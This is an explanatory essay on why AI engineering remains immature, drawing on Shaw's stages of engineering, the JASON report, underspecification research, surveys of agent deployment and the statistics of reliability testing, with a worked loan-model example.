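# Why AI Engineering Is Still Immature, and Why Errors and Attacks in Opaque Systems Are Hard to Detect

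## What makes engineering mature, and how a learned system differs from a program

AI engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining systems that contain artificial intelligence. Most of these are now learned systems, whose behaviour comes largely from a model that a computer has fitted to data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Spam filters, many credit scores, driver-assistance systems and chatbots work this way. Engineers can build such systems to perform well on average, but find it much harder to show that a particular system is dependable, meaning that people have good reason to trust its reliability, safety and security. They also struggle to tell when a system has gone wrong or someone has tampered with it. Older branches of engineering once had similar trouble, and their history can help in judging how far AI engineering has come.

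### Craft, commerce and professional engineering

In a 1990 paper on whether software engineering deserved its name, Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described three stages in the maturing of an engineering discipline. In the craft stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs build things by intuition and brute force, and pass on what they know slowly and casually. In the commercial stage, skilled craftsmen follow established procedures and watch their costs because they make goods for sale. In the professional engineering stage, educated practitioners use science to analyse designs, which makes possible applications that trial and error would not have reached.

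Scientific American (1994) printed these traits in a chart, with chemical engineering as a parallel. John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808, and by the middle of the century alkali plants were polluting the British Midlands. George E. Davis did not identify the functional operations on which chemical engineers came to base their designs until 1887. This history suggests that an industry can operate and cause damage at scale for decades before it has an engineering discipline.

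Shaw traces the same development in bridge building in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, a later set of lecture slides. Roman builders used little theory and learned from failure and repair, and their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. Their successors relied on rules of thumb about proportion as spans grew longer and structures lighter. Theory developed gradually, with statics in the late seventeenth century, tables of the properties of materials around 1750, and formal analysis of a bridge structure around 1850. An iron railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed in 1847, just as that analysis was emerging. Today Pennsylvania's transport department requires designers of simple bridges to use its software, which produces finished drawings from a statement of the problem for spans of 18 to 200 feet. For Shaw, engineering makes it possible for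 ordinary people to do what once took a virtuoso.

She lists several marks of an engineering discipline, among them reference works that make experience available to newcomers. The most important mark for AI is that engineers can predict a product's properties by analyzing its design. Software can sometimes meet that standard. Scientific American reported that Praxis, a British company, worked on an air-traffic control system whose twin networks had to deliver messages in the proper order. Its engineers tried to prove mathematically that their design would do this. The proofs failed because the design was wrong, so the engineers found the mistake early, when it was cheap to fix.

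Compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run, are the standard example of a technology that has gone through all the stages. The 1994 chart listed compiler construction, along with algorithms and data structures, among the few isolated parts of software that had become professional engineering. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a JASON study for the US Department of Defense, likewise says that compiler development went from an art form to a rigorous discipline. Compilers matured early because the definition of a programming language states what each construct means, which gives the compiler's author a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check it against. The theory of grammars also supplies standard methods for much of the rest,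 and students learn them from textbooks.

Opinions differ on how far other software has followed. JASON thought that by 2016 the methods large firms used to develop and maintain very large bodies of code were clearly recognisable as professional engineering. According to InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report of a talk Shaw gave in Amsterdam, she held that the field could not yet consistently deliver the level of assurance that society expects of engineers. Her slides contrasted that expectation with a list of failures, including Toyota's $1.6 billion payout over unexpected acceleration and a faulty update that destroyed an X-ray satellite. The two judgements are compatible, since JASON was assessing how firms manage code and Shaw was assessing how well the public is protected. But ordinary software is clearly an imperfect standard for judging learned systems, because its own engineering is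 still developing.

### How engineers make a learned system

Suppose that a lender wants a computer to sort loan applications. The example is invented, and small enough to follow in full.

In the first version, a programmer writes the rules. One rule refuses any applicant whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of monthly income. A woman who earns 36,000 a year and repays 900 a month applies, and the program refuses her, although her repayments are only 30 per cent of her monthly income of 3,000. A reviewer steps through the program with her application and finds that it calculates the ratio as 360 per cent, because two lines each divide her annual income by twelve. The reviewer fixes the fault by deleting one of those lines, and can also work out that the rule wrongly refused everyone whose true ratio was between about 3.3 and 40 per cent.

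The second version is a learned system, and making it takes five steps.

1. **Data.** The lender collects 60,000 past loans. Each record holds twenty numbers about the borrower, such as income, debts and a code for the district, and a label that says whether the borrower repaid. The engineers lock 10,000 of these records away as a held-out test set.
2. **A network.** They choose a small neural network: twenty inputs, two layers of 100 units, and one output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The output unit turns its own sum into a probability of default, *p*. Counting the constants, the network has 2,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 12,301 weights.
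3. **Training.** The weights start as random numbers. For each training loan the computer calculates *p* and then a penalty, the loss *L*, which is −log *p* if the borrower defaulted and −log(1 − *p*) if the borrower repaid. It works out how *L* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way: *w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many passes through the data.
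4. **Testing.** The engineers run the network on the 10,000 held-out loans and count how often it is right. They need loans that played no part in training, because a network can fit the accidents of its training data and do worse on anything else.
5. **Deployment.** They freeze the weights, choose a cut-off (say, refuse if *p* is above 0.2) and connect the network to the application form.

The same woman applies, *p* comes out at 0.31, and the lender refuses her again. The reviewer can trace this decision too, through about 12,100 multiplications, all visible and correct. No line divides by twelve twice. Training set the weights, and no single weight means "income" or "too much debt".

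So the reviewer has to check the data the model was trained on and the data it now receives. One branch may have recorded weekly income as monthly, clerks may have marked late payers as defaulters, or the training file may contain hardly any borrowers like her. The form may also now send income in different units from those in the training file, which is an ordinary bug that a careful reader of the code could find. Problems in the training data are harder to confirm. The reviewer can correct the records and retrain the model, but retraining can change all 12,301 weights at once, which can also change decisions that nobody had complained about.

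A lender could use a simpler formula with one weight for each of the twenty inputs, and an analyst could understand it. A model becomes hard to understand when it has many weights that act through one another, and the largest models have many billions. Engineers call a model opaque when they can read its weights but cannot tell from them why it acts as it does or what it will do next.

### JASON's two claims

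JASON, a scientific advisory panel (Federation of American Scientists, 2017), judged that AI, and deep learning especially, was "somewhere early in the second stage" of Shaw's path. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.) The panel credited deep learning with beating people at some kinds of image recognition and with making self-driving vehicles practical. But it judged deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", which include reliability, maintainability, debuggability, verifiability and resistance to attack. It saw this weakness as a potential roadblock to military use, above all in lethal systems. The panel worked from unclassified briefings, largely by academics, and heard nothing about the department's own systems under development. It ran no experiments, so its verdict is an informed opinion about the science at the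 time.

The report gives two explanations for the weakness, and they need separating.

One reason AI engineering is immature is haste. JASON wrote that the push for rapid progress had moved development away from the rigours of software engineering. Practitioners had adopted what it called a dogma of gathering a great deal of data, building in few assumptions, accepting an approximate answer, and not asking too much about how a working system works. The panel repeated a warning from engineers in the field that this was creating technical debt, the extra work that present shortcuts cause later. It thought this part of the problem could be fixed, because developers could write the code around a network to professional standards whenever they committed to the effort.

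The other explanation is that the "ilities" may be intrinsically hard to achieve in neural networks. A network has millions or billions of weights, and their values depend on the training data, the order in which the computer processes the data, and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree on rare cases. Because nobody can work out from the weights exactly how a network does what it does, JASON concluded that its response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

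The panel also argued from geometry that there will always be pockets where the network's answer is wrong. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space look like noise, and pictures of animals occupy thin, intricate slices of it, not the compact, cleanly bordered region for each animal that intuition from two or three dimensions suggests. The panel reproduced a now famous image of a panda that a network labels a gibbon.

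"Unknowable" is a strong word, since anyone who holds the weights can compute the response to any one input, as the loan reviewer did. Nobody can try every input, because twenty fields with a hundred possible values each allow 10<sup>40</sup> different applications. But the hand-written program accepts just as many, and there the reviewer could work out from two lines everyone the fault had touched. So the argument depends less on the number of inputs than on the lack of a comparable shortcut for analyzing the weights. Whether researchers can find one is an open question in principle, and JASON accordingly said only that the nature of networks "may" cause the difficulty, and that human intuition about their failures was "currently" very poor. It also suggested that engineers could work around the problem by treating the network as one component of a larger system, in which other parts supervise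 it and are themselves open to ordinary verification.

If AI engineering is immature because of haste, then time, money and discipline should close the gap, and the most careful teams should be able to show that their systems are dependable. If the cause lies in the networks themselves, some of the gap should remain even with that care, and skilled people with full access to a model should still miss faults that are known to be in it. Slow progress alone would be weak evidence for either explanation, because software engineering has also matured slowly. Software engineers took their name from a 1968 conference as an aspiration, and Shaw still thought the name premature 47 years later. Both explanations can also be true at once.

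### Secrecy and opacity

People who complain that an AI system is a "black box" can mean two different things, and JASON described only one of them.

Suppose the lender rents its loan model from a vendor. The lender sends in applications and sees only the decisions that come back, which is called black-box access. The vendor may have commercial reasons for this arrangement, and a contract, a regulator or a court could end it. A hand-written program can be kept secret in the same way. If the vendor had kept the rule about the 40 per cent private, the lender would have known just as little, but only until a competent programmer could read the code.

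Suppose the vendor hands over the network's weights, the training file and all the code. The lender's reviewer now has white-box access, the ability to examine the model's weights and internal activity. Like the reviewer in the earlier example, they can see every number but can't find the reason for the refusal. This is the problem JASON had in mind. A disclosure order can't solve it, because the vendor has already disclosed everything. If anything can, it is interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

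Disclosure is still useful, because an examiner who isn't allowed to open the training file will never find the mislabelled loans in it. But an outsider usually faces secrecy first and then the opacity of the system itself, and it is easy to think that removing one removes both.

### Errors and attacks

An error is a wrong output that nobody intended. An attack is a deliberate act that makes a system go wrong in a way the attacker wants. The two differ in intent, which a model's weights do not record.

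Suppose the loan network approves nearly everyone from one district, and many of them default. The training file may have held forty borrowers from that district who all happened to repay, or an employee may have added forty false records. If the forty records are the same in both cases, and training runs the same way from the same random starting numbers, the two networks will be identical, so no examination of the model could distinguish the accident from the fraud. The evidence is in the history of who entered the records and when, which is lost if the lender did not keep it.

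Sabotage can look like a mistake in ordinary code too. The second division by twelve might have been malicious. But a well-run software team keeps a log of who wrote each line and when, and a reviewer can see what the line does regardless of the motive.

Attacks that don't alter the model are just as hard to recognise. A dishonest broker might adjust the figures on an application little by little until the network approves it. When the borrower defaults, the loan looks like any of the other bad loans a lender expects.

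The distinction between an error and an attack still matters, because it changes how often a fault does harm. Suppose the network is badly wrong on one application in a million. A lender with 50,000 ordinary applications a year would expect to meet that fault once in twenty years, and might reasonably accept it. But someone who has found the fault can submit the same application every day. The remedies also differ, because engineers need better data after an error, but after an attack they need to know who was responsible and have to doubt everything else that person could have reached.

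## Why software engineering methods do not carry over unchanged

Software engineers control large programs with well-tried methods. They write down what the program must do, divide it into parts that they can change separately, build it so that the same source code always gives the same program, and record each version so that they can go back to an earlier one. These methods still work for the ordinary code in a learned system, which is most of its code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, estimates that machine learning code might make up at most 5 per cent of a mature system. The methods are less effective at controlling the behaviour that comes from training.

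### Examples in place of a specification

The reviewer could call the hand-written loan program wrong because it broke its 40 per cent rule, which served as a short specification. The loan network has no such rule, only its 50,000 training records. When a new applicant's figures match none of those records, the reviewer cannot look up the right answer. The loss function is exact, but it applies only to loans whose outcome the lender already knows.

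Engineers can't solve this just by deciding to write the specification first. Sculley and colleagues point out that people turn to machine learning exactly when they can't express the behaviour they want as program logic without relying on outside data. If someone could write down how to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, a programmer could code it. So haste probably doesn't explain the missing specification, at least for the system's central behaviour.

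Engineers can still write down parts of a specification. A lender, for example, might require that predicted risk never falls when an applicant's debts rise and everything else stays the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a requirement a contract if a test could show that the model violates it. The usual test on held-out data checks only one contract, which covers average performance on future data from the same source, so it gives no assurance about any particular loan application. Testers who go beyond it often lack a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a given output is correct.

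Developers tell large language models what to do in plain English, but these instructions are rarely precise enough to serve as a specification for checking the answers. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. (An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or a code editor.) The companies' requirements were loosely worded, with constraints that an outsider would not have guessed. When screening job applicants, agents scored much better on countable criteria, such as five years' experience with a programming language, than on "strong leadership potential". Experienced recruiters could easily disagree about leadership potential, so it is hard to say how far the agents fell short.

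### Entanglement and hidden dependencies

Modularity, the division of a program into parts with narrow connections between them, lets an engineer change one part and know the others will behave as before. Training an AI model removes much of this protection.

Take the simpler loan formula, with one weight for each input, and keep only three inputs: the applicant's debts, missed payments and the size of the loan. Measure each as a distance from its average, in units of its standard deviation, and measure the lender's loss on each past loan in the same way. Suppose that every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, since people with heavy debts tend to miss payments and ask for larger loans. Suppose also that the three inputs have correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 with the loss. Least squares, the standard method of fitting such a formula, then picks the weights that solve three equations:

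- *w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + 0.5*w*₃ = 0.6
- 0.5*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 0.5*w*₃ = 0.5
- 0.5*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + *w*₃ = 0.5

The solution is 0.4 for debts, 0.2 for missed payments and 0.2 for loan size.

Now the lender stops checking declared debts with a credit bureau. The applicants' mistakes are random and have the same variance as the debts themselves, so the variance of the first input doubles. Only one number in the equations changes: the first *w*₁ becomes 2*w*₁. When the lender retrains the formula, the weights are 0.16, 0.28 and 0.28. The data on missed payments and loan size have not changed, but their weights have risen by 40 per cent because both inputs carry some information about debts, and the formula now relies on them more to compensate for the less accurate debt figure.

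This also changes decisions. For example, an applicant might have debts two units above average and the other two figures each one unit below. The old formula gives 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, a worse risk than average. The new one gives 0.32 − 0.28 − 0.28 = −0.24, a better risk than average. In the hand-written program, a change to the debt calculation would have affected only the rules that used debts.

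Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also happens when engineers add or remove an input, change how they sample the data, or adjust the training algorithm's settings. An analyst can work out the effects beforehand for a straight-line formula with three inputs, but the practical way to find them for the loan network, which has 12,301 weights, is to retrain it and check the results.

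Systems are also connected through the data they take from one another. A compiler can list every piece of code that a program depends on, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common. They describe a model that learns to compensate for a badly calibrated signal from another team, then gets worse when that team corrects the signal. The loan network could fail in this way if one branch had always recorded weekly income as monthly. Training would have adjusted the network to that branch's low figures, and when a clerk corrected the form, the branch's applicants would appear to earn about four times as much.

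Other systems can also come to depend on a model without its owner's knowledge. Suppose the lender's marketing department finds the network's risk scores in a log file and starts using them to decide who gets credit-card offers. Sculley and colleagues call such a user an undeclared consumer. The next time the engineers retrain the network, different people will get the offers, and nobody on the loan team will know why card sales have changed. The cards also add to some borrowers' debts, which will appear in future loan applications, so the two systems will influence each other with no link between them in the code.

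Discipline can deal with some of this. Access controls stop undeclared consumers, and a team can use a frozen copy of another team's signal and update it only after checks, though the copy goes stale in the meantime. Entanglement has no comparable cure. Sculley and colleagues suggest training separate models and combining their outputs, but warn that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. They also suggest monitoring for changes in the predictions, which detects the effects of entanglement but doesn't prevent them. Undeclared consumers therefore give some support to JASON's explanation that AI engineering is immature because of haste, and entanglement gives some support to its other explanation, the nature of learned systems.

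The paper reports experience at one large company and does not measure how much harm any of these problems caused. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt is a useful metaphor but gives no strict measure to track over time. Software without AI also accumulates such debt. Their most dramatic example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

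### Equal scores, different behaviour

Compiling the loan program twice produces the same program, but training the loan network twice produces two different networks, because training starts from random weights. An engineer can in principle repeat a training run by recording the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices, although Sculley and colleagues note that large parallel computations can vary even then. But the seed is still arbitrary, and recording it gives no reason to think it was a good choice. How much this matters depends on how much the seed affects the resulting network.

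D'Amour and colleagues set out to measure underspecification. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The procedure has no basis for selecting among these models, so which one the engineers get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate *β* per day and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, and case counts from the first weeks determine only this difference. Growth of 0.1 a day fits *β* = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.6 with *D* = 2 equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, the share of the population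 infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = *βD*. The first pair gives *R* = 2 and a peak of about 15 per cent, while the second gives *R* = 1.2 and a peak of about 1.5 per cent. They found that the forecast depended on the starting value of *D* used in the fitting. Epidemiologists solve this problem by using other evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

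To see whether the same thing happens in deep learning, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests on the copies, each designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Some used the ordinary test images, distorted as severely as the benchmark allows. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

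| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks differed from one another about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how it would do on the distorted images. Even when their scores agreed, the networks often gave different answers. A typical pair disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary test images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

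These results show that the networks differ, but they are weaker evidence that the differences matter in use. All the networks did badly on the severe distortions, and their results varied only about twice as much on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test. The medical examples are closer to practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Their performance varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.007), though there were only 287 such pictures. The evidence was weaker for ten versions of a skin-disease classifier. The researchers tested four skin types and found variation that chance did not easily explain in one of them (*p* = 0.03), a result they call exploratory.

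Researchers made 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained each to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The researchers also measured how strongly each version linked occupations with one gender. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions. A company that chose a version by accuracy could have ended up with either extreme.

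Some failures outside the laboratory have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. Reading the ink improves the score on any test set drawn from the same clinics, so retraining would tend to reproduce the fault, and the engineers need different data. When the problem is underspecification, the same training procedure may also be able to produce a sound model, so the engineers might get the behaviour they want without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. To pick out that model, they have to test for the behaviour, which means somebody must first have thought to require it. The lack of a specification therefore also makes the fault harder to find, since even a careful team will stress-test only for the failures it has imagined.

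### Building on a vendor's model

AI developers have readily adopted version control. In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) asked 313 practitioners about 29 recommended practices, and keeping versions of data, models, settings and training scripts ranked third for adoption. A team that does this can restore last month's model along with the data, settings and scripts used to train it.

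A team that rents its model can restore less of its system to an earlier version. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the builders of 20 agents for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Seventeen of the agents ran on closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 used models without further training. A team using a closed model can keep every version of its prompts and code, but the vendor owns the weights that produce most of the behaviour and replaces them on its own schedule.

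Builders of AI applications told Pan and colleagues that their prompts, code and tests gradually come to fit one model's behaviour, so a newer model can break the application even if it is more capable in general. One team therefore kept old models running beside the new ones, which works only while the vendor still offers them. Several teams avoided fine-tuning, which is extra training on a company's own examples, partly because they would have to pay for it again after each upgrade. Sculley and colleagues described a similar problem, in which correcting an input signal damaged a system that relied on it. Their example involved one input from within the same organisation, but here another company supplies nearly all of the application's behaviour.

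The team also cannot rely on the vendor's test results to predict what an upgrade will do. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on the same tasks in two commercial agent products, and it scored 64.41 out of 100 in one and 53.45 in the other. A score depends on both the model and the software around it, and only the application's developers can test that combination. The interviews show that upgrades can break applications, but not how often.

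### What developers do about it

The early studies of practice dealt with companies that trained their own models. Serban and colleagues describe two of them. In 2019 Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft gathered the difficulties and working habits of the company's own teams and used the findings to build a scale for rating each team's maturity. Serban and colleagues thought the resulting advice was broad and often hard to act on, and noted that Microsoft could spend more on good practice than a small firm could. The ML Test Score, by Breck and colleagues, is more concrete. It lists 28 tests and monitoring practices that a team can use to score itself.

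Serban and colleagues' survey shows roughly how far this advice had spread by 2020. The two most widely adopted practices were choosing a clear measure of success for training and sharing the objective within the team. The least adopted was giving each input feature an owner and a documented reason, followed by removing unused features and running automated regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before. Fewer than one respondent in ten said their team fully followed the practice of checking data from outside sources for obvious errors. Several of these neglected practices limit the debt Sculley and colleagues had described five years earlier, and nothing about neural networks prevents a team from following them. This suggests that much of the immaturity at the time came from haste, or at least inattention. The researchers recruited respondents through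 their contacts, social media and meetup groups, and the respondents were reporting on their own teams, so practice elsewhere was probably no better.

Pan and colleagues found that developers building agents in 2025 had mostly given up trying to make the model itself dependable and instead limited what it could do. Of the deployed agents in their survey, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 agents in the interviews followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One agent that investigates faults in running computer systems had full read access but could not make changes, so engineers had to act on its reports themselves. Others worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real environment, until their output had passed rule-based checks.

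People also do much of the checking. Seventy-four per cent of respondents said they used human judgement to evaluate their agents, 52 per cent used another language model as a judge, and 42 per cent used fixed rules. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing one version with another. This is partly because it can take a long time to find out whether an answer was good. A team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval learns of a mistake when a patient's approval is late or money goes missing.

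Pan and colleagues received 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or on trial, but respondents could skip questions. The percentage for steps rests on 60 answers and the one for human evaluation on 31. With 31 answers, chance alone could move a result by about 15 points either way. According to the paper's summary, 74 per cent "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, so the figure shows how many use it at all, not how many use it most. The researchers recruited participants largely through their professional networks, an online course and events for agent developers, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Because the researchers were looking for agents that had reached users, teams whose projects had failed had little chance of being included.

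In December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues asked 27 companies with AI products how confident they were that a new version was an improvement after a model update or prompt change. Seventeen (63 per cent) had low confidence, two had none, and seven had high confidence. Seven companies (26 per cent) had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test data with an automated process for using it. At 19 of the 27 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

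The survey heard from only 27 of the 50 companies invited, all linked to a startup accelerator, and young firms are likely to have less testing equipment than banks or hospitals. Lu and colleagues asked about model updates and prompt changes in the same question, so the 63 per cent can't be attributed to vendors alone. They were also building a benchmark to fill the gap their survey found. Still, changing a prompt is about the smallest change a developer can make to this kind of system, and most of these companies could not say with confidence whether such changes helped. This is to be expected if a small edit can alter behaviour anywhere and nobody has written down what the behaviour should be.

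### The alchemy dispute

Researchers were arguing over how much such ignorance matters well before companies began to deploy agents. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award for an earlier paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Synced (2017) reported that Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". He complained that the field had accumulated tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. The next spring he went further, saying that researchers did not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another, according to the abstract of Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*.

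Yann LeCun, who then worked at Facebook and had helped to invent these methods, found this insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that understanding is good but so is inventing new techniques, and that in the history of technology, working artefacts have almost always come before the theory. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from his comparison of researchers who keep to methods they already understand to people who look for their lost keys where the light is good.

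The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that the speakers had used "alchemy" to name a way of working that yields practical results, not as an insult. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, denied that the problem was a lack of theory. "Math for math's sake won't help," he wrote. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that people could pass on what they had learned and newcomers would not have to take it for magic.

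LeCun has a strong historical case that practice can come before theory, since bridge building and the chemical industry both advanced long before their theory did. But people living near the alkali works suffered in the meantime, and the history doesn't settle how much a society should tolerate while it waits for theory. Windows on Theory offers another parallel, cryptography before its modern foundations. That parallel is worrying for AI, which people will also attack, because the next attempt may break a cipher that has survived every earlier one.

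The surveys offer some support for LeCun's view. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80 per cent of practitioners with deployed agents said they had built them to raise productivity, and 83 per cent of those who had considered an alternative preferred the agent. They didn't wait for a theory of why language models work, but found ways of using them that they thought safe enough. However, the sample consists of projects that survived, so we can't use it to estimate how often this approach fails.

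The surveys support Rahimi's reply to LeCun more than his speech. Nobody asked the developers whether they understood their models in theory. Most of the companies in Lu and colleagues' survey lacked a trustworthy way to compare today's version with yesterday's, which calls for the sort of simple experiment Rahimi was asking for. The seven companies with high confidence had chosen an answer that paired it with having an established evaluation system. Patient measurement will therefore probably close some of the gap, even if the theory is never developed.

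## What testing can and cannot show

To find out how dependable a learned system is, engineers run it on test cases and count its mistakes. They must be able to recognise mistakes and have enough cases to catch rare ones, both of which are harder than they seem.

### Recognising a mistake

Testers can run as many inputs as they like, but they often have no way of knowing what the output should have been. This is called the oracle problem. The lender in the earlier example eventually learns whether borrowers repaid the loans it granted, and can compare that with the network's predictions, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The 10,000 held-out loans are all loans that somebody approved, so they can't show how the network does on the kind of applicant the lender has always turned away.

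Metamorphic testing partly avoids the problem by checking how two answers relate to each other, which doesn't require knowing whether either is right. A tester might take 1,000 loan applications, raise the debts in each by 10%, and run the network on both versions. If the predicted risk falls when the debts rise, the tester has found a fault, even though nobody knows the applicants' true risk.

The same idea works for pictures. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies committee describes a vision system that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence that an animal was a bear rather than a dog. The committee suggests changing the backgrounds of test images, because a sound system should give the same answer whether the animal is on snow or grass. But a network can pass such tests and still be wrong. For example, one that predicted the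 same risk for every loan applicant would pass the debt test 1,000 times out of 1,000.

Another remedy is to have people grade the answers. Experts met at Harvard for two days to grade mathematical proofs written by AI models, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. One person involved called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

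Models can grade far more answers than people can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether three models had memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Another model, GPT-5, questioned each of them for up to 15 turns about every problem, while a judge model rated how much each reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away itself. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples they published. Their reading would have exposed a false alarm among those examples, but not a memorised answer that the first judge had missed. A model grader is itself a learned system, so testers need some other oracle to find out how often it is wrong.

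### The 3/*n* bound

Suppose the testers have a perfect oracle, and a system passes all *n* of its tests. It may still fail sometimes. If it fails on each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, it will pass all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the usual 95 per cent level, the testers can rule out any *p* that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest *p* they can't rule out satisfies

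(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 that it is below about 0.1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, they need about three billion tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. At one test a second, that takes 95 years. A thousand machines could run the tests in five weeks, but if people had to judge the answers at ten seconds each, the judging would take 950 years of continuous work.

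A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 4.7 billion tests in all, assuming nobody repairs the fault. If the engineers retrain the loan network to fix it, the tests of the old network, strictly speaking, no longer count.

The bound limits what testers can claim, but the true failure rate may be far lower. A perfect system would produce the same failure-free test record as one that fails once in a hundred billion cases.

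### Ultra-high reliability

A common requirement in civil aviation is that a system have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour of operation, or fewer than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system just met the requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year lifetime, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

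The difficulty is showing that a system meets it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long the testing would take. A system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failure on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With ten thousand copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would be 114 years.

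Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over its first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

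Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free run should give an observer who starts with no opinion about the program. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of running another *t* hours without one is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a one in eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. A program would need to run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

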